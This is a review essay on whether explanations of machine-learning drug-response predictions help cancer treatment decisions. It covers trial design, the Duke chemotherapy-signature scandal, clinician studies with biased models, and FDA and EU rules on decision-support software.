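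Explanations of NEO's predictions refer to tissue that a pathologist can see. In a separate dataset, the typical correlation between inferred and measured gene expression was only 0.20, but it was 0.52 for the 1,000 best-inferred genes. The best-inferred pathways mostly involved immune cells and connective tissue. High scores were associated with rapid cell division and immune activity, and low scores with an active oestrogen response, which agrees with what oncologists already knew. Because NEO was trained on patient data, it could learn how immune cells in a biopsy relate to the outcome.

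Few drugs have enough outcome data for this approach. *Fast-adapting graph neural network with prior knowledge for drug response prediction* attributes this to high costs, regulation and the slow accumulation of such data. The records that Kuang and colleagues used average about 130 patients per drug, and those in *GCNPath* average fewer than 40. NEO had more patients because it pooled everyone who received treatment before surgery. It therefore gives one probability that this treatment will work, not a separate prediction for each drug a doctor might choose.

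### Who does well and who benefits

A prognostic score predicts how well a patient will do. Trial researchers call a score predictive if it identifies patients who will benefit more than others from a particular drug. A doctor choosing between drugs needs a predictive score. The figures in the table are invented and give the share of patients alive after five years, with and without a drug.

| | With the drug | Without it | Benefit |
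|---|---|---|---|
| Score 1, high | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Score 1, low | 40% | 20% | 20 points |
| Score 2, high | 60% | 30% | 30 points |
| Score 2, low | 40% | 30% | 10 points |

Score 1 is purely prognostic, because all patients benefit equally from the drug, while Score 2 is predictive. The two scores give identical results among patients who took the drug, so a study of only treated patients can't distinguish them.

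TMEDRP's survival analysis cannot separate drug response from prognosis. Kuang and colleagues ranked 856 breast cancer patients by predicted sensitivity to cyclophosphamide and compared the top and bottom fifths. The hazard ratio was 0.50, so the group with high predicted sensitivity had about half the risk at any given time. But the patients' responses to the drug were not recorded, and the analysis did not compare treated with untreated patients. The high-sensitivity group may have lived longer because their cancers were less aggressive. Their tumours had high expression of FOXA1, which is typical of the hormone-driven luminal subtype, and of SLC7A8, a marker of good prognosis. Such tumours rarely disappear completely under treatment before surgery, and NEO gives its lowest scores to one group of them.

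The two genes also stood out for docetaxel, which works differently. A marker of sensitivity to both drugs is little help in choosing between them.

To show that a score is predictive, a trial has to measure it in everyone, assign patients at random to the drug or a control treatment whatever their score, and test whether the benefit differs between high and low scores. The quantity to test is a difference between two differences:

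(high score with drug − high score without) − (low score with drug − low score without)

This is 0 for score 1 and 20 points for score 2. Such trials have to be large. If half the patients have high scores, detecting such a difference takes about four times as many patients as detecting an overall benefit of the same size.

The control treatment also matters. Tumours hardly ever disappear without treatment, so a score like NEO's does carry some information about drug response, but it could still reflect general sensitivity, the b in the decomposition of drug response. If the control group receives another effective drug, general sensitivity improves the results in both groups and largely cancels out, so the comparison isolates the differential response.

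FELINE already has data for a small test of this kind. It included 11 patients with single-cell profiles who took letrozole alone, and Sinha and colleagues excluded them from their analysis because they had not received ribociclib. If predicted sensitivity to ribociclib also separated responders from non-responders in this group, the model would probably be detecting tumours that respond well to treatment in general.

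### Trials that chose drugs from expression

WINTHER was an early prospective trial in which a committee from five countries recommended drugs for people with advanced cancer, based partly on gene expression in their tumours (Rodon and colleagues, 2019, *Genomic and transcriptomic profiling expands precision cancer medicine*). Von Hoff and colleagues had already used tumour expression to help choose drugs in a pilot study published in 2010. The WINTHER committee first looked for a mutation that a drug could target. If it found none, it compared the RNA in the tumour with RNA from the patient's own normal tissue and ranked drugs by the differences. This comparison avoids many tissue markers, because a gene that is typical of the organ should be active in both samples.

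Of 303 people who consented, 107 received a treatment that the researchers could evaluate. DNA guided the treatment for 69 of them and RNA for the other 38. The main outcome was the share of patients whose cancer stayed under control at least one and a half times as long as on their previous treatment. This share was 22.4%, below the target set in advance. Tumours shrank, or stayed stable for at least six months, in 31.6% of the RNA group and 23.2% of the DNA group, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.37).

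In WINTHER, patients whose drugs matched their tumour's profile more closely went longer without progression. This is encouraging, but treatment was not randomised, and doctors made the final choice. Patients with fewer earlier treatments and better general health also did better, and they may have found it easier to get a well-matched drug. Lee and colleagues later found that SELECT's scores distinguished responders from non-responders in WINTHER, but this analysis also covered only treated patients.

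A larger German programme, MASTER, sequenced both DNA and RNA. *Comprehensive Genomic and Transcriptomic Analysis for Guiding Therapeutic Decisions in Patients with Rare Cancers* (Horak et al., 2021) reports on 1,310 people, 362 of whom received a recommended drug. In 35.7% of these 362 patients, the cancer stayed under control at least 1.3 times as long as on the previous treatment. This threshold is lower than WINTHER's, so the two percentages aren't comparable. MASTER also had no randomised control group, and its recommendations combined RNA with many DNA markers, so the result can't show how much the expression data contributed.

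In both studies, experts chose the drugs based on measured genes, without a deep learning model. A trial could test such a model by randomly assigning patients to two equal groups, with the model choosing the drug for one group and doctors choosing as usual for the other. Better survival in the model-guided group would show that following the model helps, but not that its explanations are right.

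## What an explanation adds to a treatment decision

Explaining a model's prediction to a doctor can help the patient only if it improves what the doctor does. In an invented example, a patient's breast cancer has spread, and a model trained on cell lines analyses the expression profile of her biopsy. For lapatinib, which blocks EGFR and HER2 (the protein made by ERBB2), the model predicts an ln IC50 1.3 lower than for an average cell line, or about a quarter of the concentration. Attribution assigns −0.9 of the −1.3 to ERBB2, so that gene is at the top of the doctor's screen.

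The argument for using this explanation has five premises, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

| Premise | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The prediction is accurate for this patient | Outcomes of similar patients who took the drug, and an estimate of the likely error |
| The attribution is faithful | Tests that change ERBB2 in the input of the unchanged model |
| ERBB2 affects the response | Experiments that alter the gene, and a test of the patient's own cancer cells |
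| Lapatinib beats the alternatives at a tolerable dose | Trials that compare treatments and record side effects |
| The doctor decides better for seeing the explanation | A randomised comparison of predictions with and without explanations |

The prediction is the weakest part. The best model in DrEval explained 19% of the variance that remained for new cell lines, which leaves a typical error of √0.81, or 0.9 times the original spread. If responses to lapatinib vary by about 1.5 around their average, the prediction reduces the uncertainty only to 1.35. The 95% range then extends 2.6 in each direction, a factor of about 14 in the IC50. If the errors are normally distributed, the chance that this tumour is more sensitive than average is about 83%, and even that assumes the model is as accurate for a biopsy as for a new cell line.

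Developers can check whether an explanation is faithful to the model by setting ERBB2 to its average value and seeing whether the predicted IC50 rises. They should then do the same with its neighbouring genes on chromosome 17.

An explanation is easiest to check when it names a gene that doctors already measure, but then it adds little to what they know. For ERBB2, the premise about biology is unusually strong, because many trials have shown that drugs against HER2 help patients whose tumours make too much of it. A pathologist can also check whether the cancer cells themselves carry the change by staining the biopsy for HER2 or counting copies of the gene, but breast cancer patients get this test anyway. If the model had ranked SYT16 first, a gene that NeurixAI also linked to EGFR inhibitors, the doctor would have no such test to order.

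An accurate prediction could also help the patient even if its explanation is wrong, and a correct explanation does not prevent harm from a poor choice of drug. If ERBB2 does drive her tumour, that supports considering any drug against HER2, not lapatinib in particular. One alternative, trastuzumab, works partly through the immune system, so a cell-line screen would underestimate its benefit.

### Comparing drugs for one patient

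Bernett and colleagues explain that drugs work at very different concentrations, so the lowest predicted IC50 doesn't identify the best drug. How each IC50 compares with the concentration the patient can tolerate matters more. The figures below are invented.

| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted IC50 (micromolar) | 0.02 | 2 |
| Highest tolerable concentration in the tumour (micromolar) | 0.005 | 8 |
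| Tolerable concentration divided by IC50 | 0.25 | 4 |

Drug A is a hundred times more potent than drug B, but the patient can't tolerate enough of it to reach its IC50, the concentration that would halve the survival of her cancer cells. Drug B can reach four times its IC50. Cell-line screens measure only the IC50. Finding the concentration a drug can reach in the body requires studies in patients, and it is hard to measure because much of a drug in the blood is bound to proteins and can't enter cells. The ratio of this concentration to the IC50 is still only a rough guide, since cells in the laboratory stay in the drug for three days, while the concentration in a patient rises and falls.

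The area under the dose-response curve doesn't solve the problem, because it depends on which doses the laboratory tested. In the invented dose-response table, cell line A had an area of 0.65 when tested from 0.01 to 10 micromolar. Testing the same cells from 0.001 to 1 micromolar would give an area of about 0.90, and the drug would look much weaker only because the laboratory used lower doses.

Another option is to choose the drug for which the patient's predicted sensitivity is furthest above that drug's average. This removes the differences in potency but ignores how often each drug works. Suppose that 5% of patients respond to drug C and 40% to drug D. A patient's score for C is three times as common among responders as among non-responders, and her score for D is uninformative. Her odds of responding to C rise from 5:95 to 15:95, a probability of about 14%, while her probability of responding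 to D stays at 40%. D is still much the better choice, although the model's most striking result, and probably its most striking explanation, is for C.

A model trained on patient data can avoid IC50 values. Han, Zhang and colleagues, in *Exploring personalized neoadjuvant therapy selection strategies*, aim to recommend breast cancer regimens by relating patients' pre-treatment data to the regimen they received and their response. However, their study is retrospective, and doctors choose regimens for reasons that also affect the outcome. If frail patients tend to get the milder regimen, it can look less effective than it is.

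### Uncertainty and the option to abstain

Accuracy on test data describes a model's average performance. As Lenhof and colleagues point out, nobody can calculate the error of a prediction for a new patient, because her response is still unknown. The doctor therefore needs an estimate of how likely the prediction is to be right. Attribution doesn't provide one, because the scores for the breast cancer patient would add up to −1.3 whether the training data included hundreds of similar tumours or none.

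Conformal prediction is one way to attach a range to a prediction. Developers set aside, say, 99 cell lines that the model hasn't trained on, record the size of its error on each, and sort the errors from smallest to largest. If the 90th error is 2.2, they report each new prediction as a range of plus or minus 2.2. The range will contain the measured response at least 90% of the time, however poor the model is, because a poor model's larger errors widen the range.

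This guarantee holds only if the new sample comes from the same population as the 99 lines, and a biopsy doesn't. Reporting the patient's prediction as plus or minus 2.2 would therefore give a false impression of precision. Recalibrating on patients would fix this in principle, but it requires patients with known outcomes for each drug. Retraining the model several times and measuring how much the predictions differ wouldn't reveal an error that every version shares, such as treating fibroblast RNA as a property of the cancer cells.

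A system should therefore also detect samples unlike anything in its training data. Lenhof and colleagues call this an integral part of reliability, but none of the 36 approaches they reviewed addressed it.

With such estimates, the system could abstain when a biopsy is too unusual, or when the ranges for two drugs overlap so much that the data don't favour either. The doctor would then choose the standard treatment. But a system can look accurate by answering only easy cases. When Park and colleagues kept only NeST-VNN's clearest predictions, for example, two thirds of the cell lines went unclassified. Developers should report both the accuracy and the share of patients who get an answer, and check that these patients do better than they would have on standard treatment.

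### The Duke signatures

Doctors have already chosen patients' drugs using a model built from cell lines that had a convincing biological explanation but did not work. In 2006, Potti and colleagues at Duke University reported that they could predict patients' responses to common chemotherapies. They took the most sensitive and most resistant lines in the NCI60, a panel of 60 cancer cell lines, found the genes whose expression differed most between them, and used these genes to build a classifier for patients. The plan was much the same as in deep learning studies, though the classifier did not use deep learning. *Discover* magazine named the work one of the top six genetics stories of the year.

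In 2007 the group added signatures for cisplatin and pemetrexed. Cisplatin kills cells by damaging their DNA, and its signature included two DNA repair genes, ERCC1 and ERCC4. Cells that repair DNA well can resist cisplatin, so the signature seemed to make biological sense. The TOP0602 trial then began using it to assign people with advanced lung cancer to cisplatin or pemetrexed, each combined with gemcitabine.

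Baggerly and Coombes (2009), in *Deriving chemosensitivity from cell lines*, tried to reconstruct the signatures from the raw data. The published cisplatin genes did not separate sensitive from resistant cell lines, but replacing each gene with the one in the next row of the data table separated them clearly. An indexing error had shifted the published list by one row. After working out which cell lines the group had used, the two statisticians ran the group's software and reproduced the published figure exactly.

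The software also produced 41 of the 45 entries in the gene list, once shifted. The other four were probes, which are spots on the array that each measure one gene. Two were for ERCC1, one for ERCC4 and one for FANCM, all DNA repair genes. The cisplatin paper had singled out these four entries as biologically interesting. Two of the probes were not on the type of array that had supplied the data, so no analysis of that data could have selected them. The original lists for docetaxel, paclitaxel and doxorubicin also each included ERCC1, ERCC4 or both, and two of those lists included ERBB2, although the software had not produced these entries.

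The biological rationale was thus plausible but not faithful, because these genes were not part of the model. It still made the model seem more credible. Baggerly and Coombes mention biological plausibility, along with apparently good predictions and stable results, as reasons the method was guiding treatment. Rerunning the software and comparing its output with the published list would have exposed the problem, but poor documentation meant that this took detective work.

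The predictions had more serious faults.

- For pemetrexed, the group had swapped the labels "sensitive" and "resistant", so the signature could steer patients towards the drug less likely to help them.
- The data for testing the doxorubicin signature had 122 samples, of which only 84 were distinct. Some appeared once as sensitive and again as resistant.
- For cyclophosphamide, the reported area under the ROC curve was 0.943, but Baggerly and Coombes could only get 0.348, worse than guessing. The NCI60 lines hardly differ in their response to this drug, which the body has to activate first.
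- A later paper's figure for temozolomide was identical to the one for cisplatin.

When Baggerly and Coombes repeated the procedure without these errors, its predictions were no better than chance.

A faithful explanation might have helped here. The doxorubicin data listed the cell line NCI/ADR-RES as sensitive, although "ADR-RES" stands for "adriamycin resistant" and adriamycin is another name for doxorubicin. This line makes large amounts of the pump encoded by ABCB1, which removes doxorubicin from cells. Signed gene scores might have shown ABCB1 pushing the prediction towards sensitivity, which would have strongly suggested that someone had reversed the labels. The published rationale contained no such clue because it consisted of genes that fitted expectations.

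In late 2009, Duke suspended its three trials based on the signatures. It restarted them after an outside review, then closed them for good in 2010, after *The Cancer Letter* reported that Potti had falsely claimed to be a Rhodes scholar. The researchers retracted the cisplatin paper that year and the original paper in 2011. Baggerly and Coombes had described the faults as simple errors, but in 2015 the US Office of Research Integrity found that Potti had committed research misconduct.

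The Institute of Medicine examined the case in its 2012 report *Evolution of Translational Omics*. It recommended that researchers make their data and code available, settle every step of the calculation before the final evaluation, and confirm the test on samples not used to develop it. It also recommended that a test guide treatment in a trial only after these steps, and that its developers consult the FDA, the US drug and device regulator, before the trial. These steps would have caught the Duke errors whether or not the gene list looked sensible.

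### Whether explanations help doctors notice errors

Even a faithful explanation of a wrong prediction protects the patient only if the doctor recognises the problem. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this with 457 hospital clinicians. They read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Everyone saw some cases with an accurate model's predictions and some with a deliberately biased model's. About half the participants, chosen at random, also saw explanations.

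*Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, by Malcom and Smith, describes one biased model that gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. The explanation was a heatmap of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the prediction. For the biased models, the heatmap highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density, which should have warned the clinicians.

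| | Change in accuracy from 73.0% without AI |
|---|---|
| Accurate model, prediction only | +2.9 points |
| Accurate model with explanation | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, prediction only | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 points |

With the biased models, explanations improved accuracy by 2.3 points, but this was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). Explanations could therefore undo more than half of the harm from biased models, or make it slightly worse. Both groups saw the same kinds of prediction, so the comparison isolates the effect of the explanation.

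Inexperience may be part of the reason. Healthcare Dive reported that nearly 67% of the participants didn't know models could be systematically biased, and the researchers suggested that training or explanations in words might work better. But a heatmap that highlights bones when the question is about lungs is a fairly obvious warning, and an oncologist would probably find it harder to notice that four genes in a list of 20 are markers of kidney tissue.

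Explanations can fail to improve treatment decisions. Suppose a model chooses the right treatment for 70 of 100 patients. The doctor follows the model unless its explanation looks wrong, in which case the doctor chooses alone and has a 50% chance of being right. If the explanation looks wrong for 40% of the model's mistakes and 10% of its correct choices, 72.5 patients get the right treatment on average. If it looks wrong for 25% of both, only 65 do. To help, an explanation has to look worse when the prediction is wrong, and many errors won't have that effect. For example, if fibroblasts in a biopsy inflate the expression of a familiar resistance gene, the explanation will look reasonable.

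A study described in the systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* points in a similar direction. In it, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with a model's predictions and 88.5% when a heatmap was added, but the gain from the heatmap was not statistically significant. They always saw the heatmap last, which gave them an extra chance to reconsider, so the design, if anything, favoured the explanation.

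The same review rated only eight studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of these, 118 people without medical expertise preferred counterfactual explanations to LRP and another attribution method. Counterfactual explanations show how an image would have to change for the prediction to change. The participants reported better understanding, more satisfaction and more trust, though more trust is only an advantage if the model is reliable.

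Some studies can't measure the risk that explanations lead people to follow wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but it tested only cases in which the advice was correct, so an explanation that merely made people follow advice more often would also have improved accuracy. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* cites earlier research in which explanations failed to protect people from wrong advice and sometimes made mistakes harder to detect.

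In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, clinicians chose an insulin dose on their own, then saw the model's dose, and then saw an explanation for it. In ten cases, the researchers secretly shuffled which contribution belonged to which feature in the explanation. If the shuffled explanations reassure doctors as much as the real ones, the doctors aren't using the explanations' content. A drug response study could include the same control by shuffling the gene scores.

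### The dispute over explanations at the bedside

*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argues that current explanation methods can't justify individual decisions. A heatmap shows where a model found something important but not what it found there, so the doctor assumes whatever seems reasonable. A doctor who sees a high importance score for ERBB2 may likewise assume that the model has recognised a HER2-driven tumour. Ghassemi and colleagues recommend relying on thorough validation instead, as medicine does with drugs whose mechanism is poorly understood. They still think explanations can help developers find faults in a model.

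The opposing argument is that validation measures how well a system performs across a group of patients, but a doctor has to treat an individual. *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* argues that an explanation lets doctors judge whether a result seems trustworthy and adapt it to the patient, instead of only accepting or rejecting it. This matters most when the doctor and the system disagree.

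Explanations may well help in this way when the fault is in the patient's data. *A validated, real-time prediction model for favorable outcomes in hospitalized COVID-19 patients* describes a model that showed doctors which measurements had contributed to each prediction. A doctor who saw that a wrongly recorded breathing rate had driven a prediction could disregard it. The paper presents this as an advantage, but testing it still requires a comparison with doctors who see only the predictions. The model was linear, so the contributions were easy to calculate, and doctors could check each measurement at the bedside. Doctors can check few of the 19,000 values in an expression profile, although ERBB2 is one of them.

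*BC-SMART* (Tang, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested AI support on a decision closer to drug choice by predicting whether chemotherapy before surgery would eliminate a breast tumour. The study used data on 705 women from four institutions. One network analyses MRI scans and another analyses images of the biopsy, and a logistic regression combines their scores with clinical variables. In patients from outside the training institutions, the area under the ROC curve was 0.901 and the accuracy 82.9%. Heatmaps show which regions mattered, and Shapley values show how much each kind of data contributed.

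Tang and colleagues then gave teams of junior and senior specialists access to the system through a web interface. Both performed better and felt more confident. This is encouraging for the system as a whole, but it doesn't show how much the explanations contributed. The predictions were accurate enough that the teams could have improved by following them and ignoring the heatmaps. To measure the explanations' contribution, the study would have needed a group that saw only the predictions, as in the study by Jabbour and colleagues, and cases in which the model was wrong, since greater confidence is harmful there.

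BC-SMART also doesn't use gene expression or choose between drugs. It estimates whether chemotherapy will work, so even a perfect explanation of its output wouldn't show whether another treatment would work better.

### What regulators require

In the United States, software that supports treatment decisions is excluded from regulation as a medical device only if it meets four legal criteria. FDA's non-binding guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets them. The software must not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns from devices that acquire signals. It must work with ordinary medical information, and it must support a health professional's judgement instead of replacing it. It must also let that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation.

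The FDA counts genetic sequences and files of a patient's genetic variants as patterns, so software that reads such a file and recommends approved drugs is a device. By contrast, software can remain unregulated if a doctor enters the result of an authorised EGFR mutation test and the software lists the drugs approved for use with that test. RNA sequencing produces an expression profile in much the same way as DNA sequencing produces a list of variants, so a drug response model that analyses an expression profile is very probably a device. A good explanation can't change that, because software has to meet all four criteria to remain unregulated.

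Under the guidance, an independent review requires much more than attribution. FDA recommends that developers state the intended patients, the inputs and their required quality, how they built and validated the algorithm, and the results of clinical studies. The software should also flag missing or unexpected data for the individual patient. In one example, a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails because doctors can't see which variables most influenced its recommendation and don't know enough about its inputs and its training and validation data. For the patient with the high ERBB2 score, a chart of gene scores would address only the first of these problems.

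The FDA requires independent review because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion. The agency considers this risk greater in urgent decisions, when doctors have no time to review the basis for a suggestion. The experiment by Jabbour and colleagues suggests that giving doctors this information may not be enough even when they have time. The FDA says some developers may need to test whether users can carry out the review.

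In the European Union, the 2017 regulation on in vitro diagnostics covers software that analyses patients' samples to predict their response to treatment. Developers must show that what the test measures is linked to the patient's condition, that the test measures it correctly, and that the results are clinically accurate. A test that is needed to use a medicine safely and effectively counts as a companion diagnostic, and an independent body must assess it before it goes on sale.

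The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies AI as high-risk when it is used in diagnostics that need third-party assessment under the EU's diagnostics regulation. Developers must make these systems transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately, and must state their accuracy and known limitations. The people who oversee a system must be able to override it and be aware of automation bias. The Act also gives individuals a right to an explanation of certain decisions, but only for a separate list of uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring. In late 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules and loosening how they apply to medical devices. Neither the diagnostics regulation nor the Act, as adopted, specifically requires a trial showing that explanations improve doctors' decisions.
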